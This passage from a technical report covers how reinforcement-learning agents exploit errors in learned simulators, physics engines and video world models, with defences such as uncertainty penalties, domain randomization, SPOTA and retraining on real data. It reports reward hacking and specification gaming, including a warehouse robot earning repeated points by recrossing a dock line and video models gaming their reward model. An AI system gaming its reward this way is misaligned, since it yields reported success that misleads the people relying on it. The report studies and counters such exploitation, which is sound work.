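Suppose three networks predict returns of 16, 16 and 2 for the route through the rack, and all three predict 11 for the aisle. The rack route has a higher average, 11.3, but its worst case is 2, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the aisle. Domain randomization, which trains a policy on many random versions of a simulator, is usually used to maximize average return instead.

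Foffano tested the method on three small tasks (crossing a frozen lake, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum) and reports that the policies were more robust to model errors than policies optimized as if the simulator's predictions were correct. The adversary can choose only outcomes that some network in the ensemble predicts, so the method may not protect against errors when none of them predicts the true outcome. It can also make the agent too cautious, because it assumes the worst at every step even if the bad outcomes are unlikely or could never happen together. With an exact simulator, the set contains only one model, so the adversary has no alternatives to choose from. The method doesn't correct a faulty reward, because the adversary changes only the transitions.

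Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reverse the game. They look for a simulator that can withstand any policy, instead of a policy that can withstand any simulator. The simulator *M̂* should solve

min over *M̂* of max over π of |*V*(π, *M*) − *V*(π, *M̂*)|,

where *M* is the real environment. The adversary picks the policy with the largest model gap, and the engineer then retrains the simulator to shrink that gap.

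Trying every policy is impossible, so Dann and colleagues turn the search into a second reinforcement learning problem, which they call the Error-MDP. An agent acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the size of the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to go where the simulator is wrong. If *V*ₑ is the highest return any policy can earn this way, then no policy's model gap exceeds γ*LV*ₑ, where *L* is the most the value can change per unit of distance between states. If γ = 0.99, *L* = 2 and *V*ₑ = 5, no policy's simulated return is off by more than 9.9.

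In practice, another network, the *critic*, estimates the simulator's errors by learning to tell real next states from simulated ones. In one test, an agent had to cross a space through a narrow gap in a strong downward wind. The first recordings came from random actions and contained little data from the gap, so the simulator mispredicted the wind. The critic detected these errors, and the next rounds of data collection concentrated on the gap until the predictions were accurate.

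On five control tasks, the method reduced prediction error in the most sensitive regions, such as where a foot touches the ground, by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 while error in the sensitive region fell from 0.178 to 0.081. But this comparison favours the new method, because the ordinary simulator trained only on the initial data, which was chosen to contain few examples from those regions. The new method could also request data from any state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

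In a second, fairer comparison, both methods took a million steps in the real environment, but the baseline collected its data by pursuing the task's reward and trained its simulator in the ordinary way. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each simulator, with no penalty for uncertainty. The policies trained in their own simulator were near-optimal on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's failed on three. This suggests that the planner may not have to be cautious if the simulator has been corrected well enough, at least on simple control tasks.

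### Collect real data where the planner goes

Seeking out the simulator's errors can be dangerous with a real machine, and it can waste effort on errors that no useful plan would encounter. A more efficient option is to carry out the planner's own plans, record the results, retrain the simulator and plan again. If the simulator predicts that the robot can pass through a rack, one slow trial adds evidence that it can't.

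Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, combine this approach with an uncertainty penalty. Their agent uses its policy to generate several candidate actions, simulates a few steps after each, and adds up the predicted rewards *R* and the ensemble's disagreement *U*. It then chooses differently depending on where it is acting:

- In simulated training, it picks the action with the highest *R* − *aU*.
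- In the real environment, it picks the action with the highest *R* + *bU*.

Here *a* and *b* are positive settings. Suppose both are 2, the aisle has *R* = 11 and *U* = 1, and the rack route has *R* = 16 and *U* = 4. In simulated training, the aisle scores 9 and the rack route 8, so the robot practises using the aisle. In the real environment, the aisle scores 13 and the rack route 24, so the robot tries the rack route and finds it blocked. The agent thus collects data about uncertain plans that look rewarding, without training its policy on predictions that may be false.

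Adding COPlanner to existing methods nearly doubled what they learned from a given amount of real data. It also improved performance by 16.9 percent on one set of control tasks, 32.8 percent on another and 9.6 percent on tasks with camera images. All of these tasks were simulated, so a failed trial did no damage. A physical robot would need a speed limit or a human supervisor before testing its most uncertain plans.

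New data correct false transitions because each recording shows what happened after an action. They don't correct a badly written reward, because the same faulty code calculates the reward in every new recording. When the warehouse robot crosses the dock line a second time with the same crate, the recording includes another 20 points. If the simulator had predicted no reward for the second crossing, retraining makes it possible for the planner to find the loophole. The specification gap can then grow from zero to 200 while the model gap shrinks.

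Someone has to supply information that the reward code doesn't contain. Dann and colleagues suggest using their game to train a reward model, with people taking the place of the critic. A policy maximizes the current reward model, people compare its behaviour with better alternatives, and the engineer retrains the reward model on their judgments. This process also collects data where the planner exploits an error, but it depends on people recognizing bad behaviour. With an exact simulator, the only parts of the loop still worth running are this one and retraining the value function.

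### Good predictions can still produce bad plans

Engineers usually judge whether a simulator is good enough by its *validation loss*, its prediction error on recordings held back from training. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) explain that this check is weak because a simulator can predict well on average and still be wrong where an error would change the choice of plan. They call this problem *objective mismatch*.

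Researchers trained 1,000 simulators for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for Half-cheetah, then planned with each one using the cross-entropy method. Simulators with better one-step predictions on recordings of expert behaviour tended to produce higher rewards. There was no clear relationship between prediction accuracy and reward when accuracy was measured on data covering the whole range of states and actions. In the pole task, some simulators also became worse for planning as training went on, even though their validation loss was still improving slowly after 500 passes through the data.

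In a more extreme test, Lambert and colleagues started with a pole-balancing simulator that gave an average reward of 176. They altered only its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy on held-out data improved slightly. Two simulators with almost the same validation loss can therefore lead to very different behaviour. The test doesn't show how often ordinary training produces this failure, because the researchers searched for it on purpose.

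One remedy is to train the simulator with more weight on data near the best path. Lambert and colleagues used weights that fall exponentially with distance from an expert's path, and the planner learned the pole task from less data. But the method requires knowing a good path in advance. When they kept only data very close to the path, the planner did worse because the simulator couldn't predict what would happen after a small deviation.

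An engineer should therefore save several versions of the simulator during training, plan with each one, and compare the real returns of the resulting plans. Even a few real trials are more informative than a further drop in validation loss. The engineer still has to score the same trials on the intended goal to find out whether a higher return means better performance.

The table gives the likely effect of each defence with a learned simulator:

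| Defence | Value gap | Model gap | Specification gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter planning horizon | Can grow, because more depends on the value function | Usually shrinks | Shrinks only if the loophole lies beyond the horizon |
| Short rollouts from real states | Can grow through edge-of-reach errors | Usually shrinks | Little effect |
| Staying near the data or a trusted policy | Usually shrinks | Usually shrinks | Shrinks if the trusted behaviour doesn't exploit the reward |
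| Uncertainty penalty | Can shrink if it keeps the agent away from edge-of-reach states | Shrinks unless the networks share the error | Shrinks only if the loophole lies in uncertain states |
| Planning for the worst model | No direct effect | Shrinks if some network predicts the real outcome | Little effect |
| Training the simulator against the worst policy | No direct effect | Shrinks | Little effect, and can grow if the agent learns of a loophole |
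| Real data from the planner's own plans | Shrinks if the value function trains on them too | Usually shrinks | Can grow, unless people also correct the reward |

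## Move a policy from a physics engine to a robot

Many robot policies train in a physics engine, whose errors come from approximations that programmers chose, not from gaps in data. During training, a policy that exploits a bug in the engine, as in box-surfing, earns genuine points. On the robot, the same behaviour is model exploitation because the physical world doesn't contain the bug. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the *reality gap*.

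### Contact, friction and time steps

An engine advances in steps of a few milliseconds, and many of the problems arise when two bodies touch. If they overlap at the end of a step, the engine has to push them apart. The engine MuJoCo does this gradually, as if the surfaces were soft, while PhysX does it within a single step. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit bodies passing into each other, false impulses, or contacts that stick when they should slide. Soft contact can also let a part slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam.

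*IndustReal* (2023) addresses this problem when training a robot arm to insert pegs into holes. The method measures how deeply the parts passed into each other in each simulated episode. It discards the return if the depth exceeded 1 mm and weights the remaining episodes according to depth. This produced less overlap and better learning than using every episode equally. The comparison was in simulation, so it doesn't show how much the model gap shrank.

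A policy can also come to depend on how an engine solves its equations. In PhysX, a joint often fails to reach its commanded position within one step, and how far it gets depends on the solver's settings. *SILO* (2026), a paper on cable routing, explains that policies adapt to this during training, so the same commands move a real robot differently. SILO therefore keeps the simulator running during deployment and has the robot follow the simulated motion instead of the original commands.

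An engine's errors can lower a score as well as raise it. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in several robot benchmarks. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second and it flew out, although no part of the robot was touching it. The engine, PhysX, had computed a false overlap between the can and the basket wall. Across 99 such events, the median false overlap was 21.5 mm, and an object has to move at about 5.4 metres per second to cover that distance in one step.

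The cause was a fixed threshold that made PhysX mishandle very small triangles in its distance calculation. With a smaller threshold, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations had failed in the same way, so this was not an exploit the policy had learned. But the fault also occurred in some successful episodes, and a can that flew out sometimes landed back in the basket. A policy trained on such episodes could learn to avoid good placements or rely on lucky bounces.

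### Noise and the reality gap in the 1990s

Robotics researchers met these problems long before they used deep learning. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, described a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They measured how its sensors and wheels behaved, fitted equations to the measurements, and evolved small neural networks to avoid obstacles or approach a lamp. They ran five evolutions per task at each of three noise levels, and scored out of 10 how closely the real robot's behaviour matched the simulation:

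| Noise in the simulator | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers scored the robots themselves, so small differences in score mean little, but individual robots showed why the noise level matters. One controller that evolved without noise circled the room by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot's turns were never exact, and it hit things because the controller ignored the sensors on one side.

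Another controller exploited simulated noise that was too strong. It used two light sensors, one on each side. When the robot faced the lamp, both readings were slightly too low to drive it forward. In the simulator, the doubled noise often raised both readings at once, and the robot advanced. The real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that a controller can rely on noise if the noise is the same in every trial, so the simulator should change between trials. Jakobi divided the simulator's contents into two groups. The *base set* contains the interactions that the task needs and that the simulator models from reality. These should vary a little, so that controllers tolerate modelling errors. The *implementation aspects* have no basis in reality and should vary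 so much that no reliable controller can use them.

In one test, a Khepera robot had to drive into a T-shaped maze, detect which side a light shone from, and turn towards that side at the junction. Jakobi's simulator treated the walls as one endless straight corridor and filled in the sensor readings at the junction with values that changed from trial to trial. The simulator was about 300 lines of code, and controllers that succeeded reliably in it also worked on the robot. Jakobi hypothesized that a simulator built this way could be very inaccurate and still produce controllers that work on a real robot. However, if there is too much variation, no reliable controller evolves.

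### Why the best score over sampled worlds is too high

The modern form of this idea is *domain randomization*. For each training episode, the engineer randomly draws physical parameters, such as masses, friction and delays, from chosen ranges, and the policy learns to do well on average across them. Training can use only a finite number of these simulated worlds, so the policy can still overfit to them.

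Suppose a warehouse floor is equally likely to be grippy or slippery. Driving fast returns 10 on a grippy floor and 0 on a slippery one, while driving slowly returns 6 on either. Driving fast therefore averages 5 and driving slowly averages 6, so the robot should drive slowly. If the engineer samples only one floor, the best policy on that sample scores 10 when the floor is grippy and 6 when it is slippery. Its expected score is 8, which is 2 more than any policy can truly average. With two sampled floors the best score averages 7, and with three it averages 6.75.

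Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this excess the *simulation optimization bias*. If *J*(π) is a policy's expected return over all possible worlds and *Ĵ*ₙ(π) is its average over *n* sampled worlds, the bias is

E[max over π of *Ĵ*ₙ(π)] − max over π of *J*(π).

This bias can never be negative, for the same reason that the best-looking plan in a learned simulator tends to be overrated. Here the choice is between policies, and the errors come from the sample of worlds. Muratore and colleagues also prove that adding more worlds never increases the expected bias.

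An engineer cannot compute the bias directly, because that would require the best policy over infinitely many worlds, but can estimate the *optimality gap*, which is how far a candidate policy falls short of the best one. To do this, the engineer samples some worlds, finds the best policy for them, and subtracts the candidate's score on those worlds from that policy's score. On average, the result equals the true gap plus the bias, so it is a cautious estimate that tends to overstate the gap. In the warehouse, driving fast has a true gap of 6 − 5 = 1. Measured on one sampled floor, its gap is 0 or 6, or 3 on average, which is the true gap of 1 plus the bias of 2.

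### How SPOTA decides when to stop training

Muratore and colleagues turned this estimate into an algorithm called SPOTA, which works in rounds:

1. Draw a set of random worlds, five in the first round, and train a *candidate policy* on them.
2. Draw a new set of worlds, start from the candidate, and train a *reference policy* on the new set. Do this 20 times.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's worlds, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and subtract the candidate's return from the reference's.
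4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the average difference. If it is at or below a chosen threshold, stop. Otherwise, start a new round with more worlds.

Training may not find the best policy for a set of worlds, so the candidate sometimes beats a reference on worlds that only the reference trained on. SPOTA then looks for another reference that does better on those worlds, and counts the difference as zero if none beats the candidate.

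SPOTA computes the bound by bootstrapping. It draws 1,000 random samples from the measured differences, with replacement, and averages each sample. If *Ḡ* is the original average and *Q* is the 5th percentile of the 1,000 averages, the bound is 2*Ḡ* − *Q*. For example, if the average difference is 40 and the 5th percentile is 32, the bound is 48, and SPOTA would stop if the threshold were 50.

The researchers tested SPOTA on two real machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate to bring a ball to its centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The thresholds were 50 and 60 respectively, and the final bounds were 46.42 and 55.14. Simulated episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps for the ball and 2,500 for the pole, with a reward of at most 1 per step. Policies trained in a single simulated world solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only 2 of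 40 trials with the ball and none of 10 with the pole. SPOTA's policies mostly transferred without further training.

Policies from EPOpt, a randomization method without SPOTA's stopping test, did too. The experiments are therefore better evidence for randomization than for the stopping rule, which takes a lot of computation because every round trains 21 policies. The bound also covers only worlds like those the engineer sampled, so an error that all of them share adds nothing to the estimated gap. All the policies did worse on the real Cart-Pole than in simulation, which the researchers attribute to effects missing from their equations, such as wear on a plastic gear.

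### When randomization works and when it fails

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, worked out when randomization should succeed. They assume that the real world is one of the simulated worlds and that training finds the policy with the best average return. If there are *M* worlds and an episode lasts *H* steps, the policy falls short of the best policy for the real world by at most a constant times

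*D*√(*M*³*H* log(*MH*)).

Here *D* is an upper bound on the expected time the robot needs to get from any state to any other. Making an episode four times as long roughly doubles the upper bound on the total loss, so the bound per step roughly halves. If the worlds are different enough to tell apart, the total loss grows even more slowly.

This guarantee needs a policy with memory, so that the robot can work out which world it is in. A warehouse robot that brakes once to test the floor can then drive fast if the floor is grippy and slowly if it isn't. Its average return is close to 8, while the best policy without memory earns 6. The guarantee also needs *D* to be finite. If the robot can fall and break, *D* is infinite because the robot can't return to its earlier states, and the loss can then grow in proportion to the length of the episode.

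Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The main term of the guarantee is then divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. If an engineer doubles the ranges of ten independent, uniformly drawn parameters, that probability falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, and the guarantee becomes about a thousand times weaker. Wider ranges therefore have a clear drawback, although the actual loss may be much smaller.

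Randomly drawn parameters can also produce impossible scenes. If the engineer draws the sizes of a can and a basket separately, the can may start inside the basket's wall, and PhysX may then throw it out violently. Badly matched joint settings cause similar trouble. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) shows a simulated suitcase whose lid slammed shut as soon as the simulation began. If the task rewarded a closed lid, every policy would get credit, whatever it did. An engineer should therefore draw related parameters together and discard any scene in which objects overlap or move before the robot touches them.

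Varying the physics doesn't necessarily hide a bug in the code either. When Zhou and colleagues placed a can at 300 resting positions in the basket, PhysX threw it out of the basket from 91 percent of them. Making the can ten times heavier lowered this only to 90 percent. MuJoCo, with its default settings, threw the same can out from 5 percent of the positions.

### Fit the engine to real data

An engineer can also measure the real world instead of training a policy for many possible ones. In *system identification*, the engineer records the robot's movements and adjusts the engine's parameters until the simulated movements match. This allows a less cautious policy, because the policy doesn't have to work on floors the robot will never walk on. But the method needs real data and can adjust only the engine's existing parameters. If the equations leave out a worn gear, the fit may compensate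 with a false value for friction, which may be wrong for other movements. *World Translation* (2026) describes the choice as one between a suboptimal policy and a simulator that can't represent effects outside its equations.

Chen and colleagues note that engineers usually combine the two methods by calibrating a simulator first and then randomizing it, which makes the random worlds more likely to include the real one.

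### Engines with learned parts

A *hybrid engine* adds a neural network to the hand-written physics to correct errors that adjusting the parameters can't fix. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) gives examples including contact between objects and the air forces on fast drones. A planner can exploit the network's errors too, so the engineer has to decide how much of the engine the network may change.

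Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, confined the network to the motors of a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. They recorded 6.5 minutes of walking, replayed the recorded commands in MuJoCo, and trained a network μ to adjust each command so that the simulated joints moved like the real ones. In simplified form, the network minimizes the average of

‖*f*(*s*,*a*) − *f*ₛᵢₘ(*s*, *a* + μ)‖²,

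where *f* gives the real robot's next state and *f*ₛᵢₘ gives the engine's. The engine still calculates all the collisions and movements, so the network can't make a foot pass through the floor by predicting that it does.

The researchers then trained new policies with and without the correction. At similar running speeds, the policy trained with it used 20 percent less torque, the turning force of the motors. When commanded to run at 3 metres per second, the policy trained without it overheated the motors within seconds and triggered a safety shutdown, while the policy trained with it ran at 3.13 metres per second.

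The jumping experiment comes closest to testing for exploitation. Both versions first learned to copy a recorded jump, and both worked on the robot. The researchers then trained them further to jump as high as possible. The version without the correction now failed on landing, while the other jumped higher and landed safely. Fey and colleagues suggest that the uncorrected policy exploited errors in the simulated motors, and its failure after extra optimization fits that explanation. But higher jumps also land harder, so an error in simulating impacts could have caused the failure without any exploitation. The uncorrected policies had trained with more randomization of the robot's parameters, but this didn't prevent the failure.

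A learned correction can also compensate for the wrong error. In MuJoCo, raising the robot by 2 mm roughly halves the force between its feet and the floor. If a replay starts at the wrong height, the network learns to correct for the height error instead of for the motors. To avoid this, the researchers estimated the foot position that would reproduce the real contact forces. In a test that transferred policies between two simulators, this raised the share of runs in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds from 49.8 to 96.7 percent. Their network leaves out the slow effects of motor temperature and any influence of one motor on another.

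He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, gave a network a larger role. It replaces MuJoCo's own calculation whenever a robot arm's tool strikes a block. They trained it on 100,000 simulated collisions, used 10 real ones to estimate friction and damping, and then adjusted the network slightly on the same 10. To test it, they searched for the strike that should send a block to a target, carried it out on a real arm, and measured how far from the target the block stopped:

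| Source of the collision predictions | Half-cylinder (cm) | Square (cm) | Triangle (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 2.45 | 2.22 | 2.51 |
| Network trained on 10 real collisions only | 3.63 | 2.43 | 3.03 |
| Network trained on simulated, then real collisions | 1.59 | 1.63 | 1.85 |

A network trained on too little data thus made the engine worse than the hand-written physics alone. Even with the best network, the engine made large errors in predicting which way the square and triangular blocks faced. The hybrid engine still helped reinforcement learning. On three routes along which the arm had to knock a half-cylinder, policies trained in the hybrid engine completed 18 of 30 real trials, compared with 7 of 30 for policies trained in plain MuJoCo. However, each pair of shapes needs its own network, and a search could exploit the network's errors on strikes far from the training data, as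 with any other learned simulator.

### Tell a physics fault from a reward fault

A robot that damages itself may have a bad simulator or a bad reward, and the broken part looks the same either way. Suppose two walking policies each return 100 in the engine, and each wears out an ankle, which the owner counts as a loss of 60:

| | Reward counts only distance | Reward also subtracts ankle wear |
|---|---|---|
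| Return in the engine | 100 | 100 |
| Real return, same reward | 100 | 40 |
| Real score on the intended goal | 40 | 40 |
| Model gap | 0 | 60 |
| Specification gap | 60 | 0 |

In the first case, the reward had no term for the ankle, so a better engine would not help. In the second, the reward was right, but the engine wrongly predicted that the foot would land gently.

To tell whether the reward or the physics is at fault, the engineer can compare the simulated and real forces on the damaged part. If the engine predicted the high force and the policy still scored well, the reward needs a penalty. If it predicted a low force, the physics needs repair. Fey and colleagues made this comparison for running by replaying the same recorded commands in both versions of their engine. The correction reduced the error in total torque by 69 percent, which suggests that faulty motor physics contributed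 to the overheating. In the half-cylinder experiments, the reward already included a penalty of 10 for knocking the block out of the safe area. Some strikes that looked safe in simulation still knocked it out on the real table, so a larger penalty would have been the wrong repair.

Domain randomization can't fix a flawed reward. Stepping back and forth over the dock line earns points on every kind of floor, so a robot trained on many floors will probably learn to do it more reliably.

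### Checks before the robot runs at full power

The easiest checks come first, and the ones that could break something come last. After any repair to the reward or the engine, the engineer should retrain the policy and repeat the checks from the beginning.

1. *Score the simulated runs on the intended goal.* Include joint forces, impacts and motor load, even if the reward ignores them. This can reveal a faulty reward before the robot moves.
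2. *Look for impossible physics.* Record the deepest overlap between bodies and any sudden change in speed, and watch the runs in which they occur.
3. *Change the engine.* Replay the same actions with one solver setting changed, as Zhou and colleagues did, then run the policy in a second engine. A success that depends on one setting is suspect.
4. *Test in new random worlds.* Use worlds that played no part in training, and compare the policy with others trained on those worlds, as SPOTA does.
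5. *Replay real movements.* Take recordings from an older policy that is known to be safe, run the same commands in the engine, and compare the positions and forces.
6. *Try a less optimized version on the robot.* Limit its speed and torque, and support the robot if it could fall. Then try the final version under the same limits. If the model gap is much larger for the final version, training has probably exploited the engine.
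7. *Raise the limits in stages.* Keep measuring temperature and wear, because a motor that stays cool for ten seconds may overheat in ten minutes.

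## Train and test agents in generated video and text worlds

A physics engine needs equations for everything the robot touches, which makes tasks like folding a towel hard to simulate. A *video world model* is a learned simulator that doesn't need those equations. It learns from recordings to predict what the robot's cameras will show after each action, and a policy can then train on the predicted video. Its errors are easy to miss because they look realistic. For example, the video may show a gripper lifting a cup that a real gripper would have missed.

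### How a policy trains inside a video model

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, combined three neural networks:

- The *policy* receives recent camera images and a written instruction, and chooses the next eight actions.
- The *video model* takes the last four frames and those eight actions, and generates the next eight frames.
- The *success judge* checks the resulting video for signs that the robot completed the task.

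The policy and the video model take turns until the attempt is over. Only the opening frames come from the real environment.

The policy learns by a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It makes several attempts from the same opening frames, which is hard to arrange with real objects. Each attempt earns a reward *R* of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and GRPO computes its *advantage*:

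*A* = (*R* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training raises the probability of actions from attempts with a positive advantage. In a group of eight attempts, each success has an advantage of 1.73 if there are two successes, and 2.65 if there is only one. A single invented success among seven failures therefore influences the policy more than either of two genuine successes would.

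Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks, such as assembling three pieces. The original policy, trained by imitation, succeeded 33.6 percent of the time. Training in the video model raised this to 47.1 percent with 128 recorded attempts and 57.6 percent with 1,280. GRPO without a video model reached only 37.1 percent with 1,280 attempts, because it used each attempt only once. On a real robot that had to fit a square onto a stick with 5 mm of clearance, success rose from 53 to 70 percent (from 16 to 21 successes in 30 trials), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

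Dreamer 4, the Minecraft agent, also trains inside a video model. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* notes that this can be slow, because many video models generate each frame by removing noise in repeated passes. Removing noise from several future frames at once can help. Checking for a model gap is much easier for Dreamer 4 than for a robot, because the agent can play the real game.

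### Why successful demonstrations are not enough

Most robot recordings show someone doing the task correctly, so when a gripper closes around a cup in them, the cup nearly always rises. A video model can predict such recordings well without learning how far off the gripper must be to miss. If a policy closes the gripper 2 cm too far to the left, the model may show the cup rising anyway.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, saw this in existing video models, including Cosmos-Predict 2, which often showed success when the actions were slightly wrong. They retrained Cosmos-Predict 2 on a mixture of successes and near misses. They also gave it an extra output that predicts whether the attempt has succeeded, so the video model doubles as the success judge. The table shows how often the outcome in the generated video matched the true one:

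| Version of the video model | Simulated task 1 (percent) | Simulated task 2 (percent) | Real robot (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without near misses in the data | 60 | 66 | 54 |
| Without the success output | 68 | 70 | 80 |
| With both | 92 | 90 | 90 |

Learning to predict success thus improved the video as well, probably because it made the network attend to small differences that decide the outcome.

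Invented successes benefit weak policies most, because weak policies fail more often. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared video models with a physics engine on two-armed robot tasks. For the existing models, the relationship was roughly

predicted success rate = 0.919 × true success rate + 0.087.

This formula gives an apparent success rate of 8.7 percent for a policy that never succeeds and 91.4 percent for one that succeeds 90 percent of the time. Further training to make the video follow the actions reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

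### Policies that exploit invented successes

Near misses in the original data do not cover every mistake a policy will make later. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, a real robot had to push a cube into a dustpan. After a first round of training in the video model, the policy tended to move the gripper in front of the cube instead of pushing it properly. The researchers call this reward hacking and attribute it to the video model's poor predictions for such movements. In this report's terms it is model exploitation, because the reward was intended for getting the cube into the dustpan.

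They recorded the new policy's attempts on the real robot, added them to the data, retrained the video model and trained the policy again. The policy then made more precise movements. Over the two rounds, success on the cube task rose from 26.7 to 40.0 and then 53.3 percent. Success at placing a cup on a plate rose from 13.3 to 36.7 and then 50.0 percent.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, tracked a policy's success rate inside and outside their video model during training. The rate inside could keep rising while the rate outside lagged behind. After they retrained the video model on attempts by the updated policy, the two rates agreed better.

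They also tested whether the improvement came only from having more data. On two groups of simulated tasks, a video model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy produced a policy with a 75.8 percent success rate. Adding 1,000 more attempts by the original policy raised this to 77.5 percent, while adding 1,000 by the updated policy raised it to 82.5 percent. The extra recordings were more useful when they showed the updated policy's own mistakes.

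### Other defences against invented successes

Errors can build up over a long generated video, so Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the policy usually failed. This resembles the short rollouts from real states in other learned simulators. Without these starts, the success rate in the same test fell from 82.5 to 79.7 percent.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended this to a four-stage task of about 700 control steps, in which a two-armed robot packs a phone into a box and closes the lid. When the video model generated the whole attempt, it increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. In one example, an object disappeared from the video. The researchers therefore started rollouts from recorded frames at the beginning of each stage and rewarded the policy for completing that stage.

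Short rollouts alone were not enough, because how often training started from each stage also mattered. When the researchers divided the rollouts equally among the stages, the robot packed the phone in 15 of 20 real trials, up from 6 before training. When they started from each stage as often as the policy would naturally reach it, the robot succeeded in only 4. It reached the final stage in 18 of those 20 trials but rarely closed the lid, probably because it had practised this too little.

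Random exploration can also give a video model inputs unlike its training data. Adding separate noise to each action in a sequence makes the arm jitter, which the model may predict badly. Zhou and colleagues instead added the same random shift to every action in the sequence. On two simulated tasks with random starting positions, final success rates were 91.8 and 93.8 percent with the shared shift, compared with 74.2 and 86.3 percent with separate noise. Smoother movements may also improve exploration in general, so better predictions may not explain the whole gain.

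Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, trained another network to recognize unreliable video. It gives each short clip a score *H* between 0 and 1, based on how badly similar predictions differed from recordings. The policy then receives the reward

*R̂* = (1 − α*H*) × *R*,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If α = 0.5 and *H* = 0.6, a reward of 1 falls to 0.7. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels any factor they all share. If the suspicious success is the only one in its group and every failure earns zero, its advantage is 2.65 with or without the discount. The penalty helps only when the group also contains rewards from more believable video, or when it reduces the false reward to zero.

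Policies trained in these video models have generally improved on real robots:

| Method | Real task | Success before (percent) | Success after (percent) | Trials per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Fit a square onto a stick | 53 | 70 | 30 |
| World-VLA-Loop | Place a cup on a plate | 13.3 | 50.0 | 30 |
| World-VLA-Loop | Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7 | 53.3 | 30 |
| WoVR | Three tasks with a Franka arm | 51.1 | 80.0 | 30 |
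| WoVR | Three tasks with a Piper arm | 15.5 | 28.9 | 30 |
| HaWMPO | Two tasks with a G1 robot | 67.5 | 80.0 | 20 |
| WoVR+ | Six tasks with a two-armed robot | 39.2 | 55.8 | 20 |
| WoVR+ | Pack a phone | 30 | 75 | 20 |

The tasks and robots differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. Some video models had also trained on real attempts that the original policy never saw, so the gains do not come from simulated practice alone.

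### Compare training in the video model with training in the original simulator

Zhou and colleagues also ran a swap test. They trained the same policy in several video models and in the simulator that those models imitate, keeping the learning algorithm, success judge and starting states the same. They then measured success in the original simulator, which was therefore the exact simulator for this comparison:

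| Where the policy trained | Adjust a bottle (percent) | Press a bell (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70.7 | 72.7 |
| Ctrl-World, an earlier video model | 76.6 | 78.5 |
| WoVR, adapted to three cameras | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| WoVR+ | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Exact simulator, limited number of attempts | 68.8 | 79.3 |
| Exact simulator, until training levelled off | 94.5 | 98.8 |

With unlimited practice, the exact simulator produced the best policies, but the best video model came within about 3 points on one task and 5 on the other. When attempts in the exact simulator were limited, the video model did much better, because a policy can keep practising in it without using more of those attempts. On these short tasks, too little practice hurt performance more than the video model's remaining errors did. The phone-packing results suggest that errors matter more in longer tasks.

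### When the video model exploits its own reward

In all these experiments, reinforcement learning changed the robot's policy. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used it to change the video model instead. The video model generated several videos of a robot following an instruction, a reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring videos more likely. The video model could therefore exploit faults in its own reward, even though no robot was acting on its predictions.

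| | Robot policy exploits the video model | Video model exploits its reward |
|---|---|---|
| What training changes | The robot's actions | The generated video |
| What is wrong | The predicted outcome of an action | The score given to a video |
| How to check | Carry out the actions on the robot | Compare the video with the instruction and the laws of physics |
| Likely repair | Record the failures and retrain the video model | Correct the reward |

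Li and colleagues trained video models with two general-purpose reward models and found four kinds of reward hacking. In some videos, blur, shadows or other objects hid physical errors. Others showed almost no movement, simplified the background, or seemed to follow the instruction while breaking physical laws. The rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training, so the evidence comes from inspecting individual videos rather than from a steadily rising score. If a robot policy were later trained in such a model, the policy's mistakes might never appear in the generated video.

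Their replacement reward comes from a system that describes what is visible before it reads the instruction. It then lists what the task requires, checks the video again and scores task completion *T*, physical plausibility *P* and visual quality *V*:

reward = (0.70*T* + 0.20*P* + 0.10*V*) × (0.5 + 0.5*P*).

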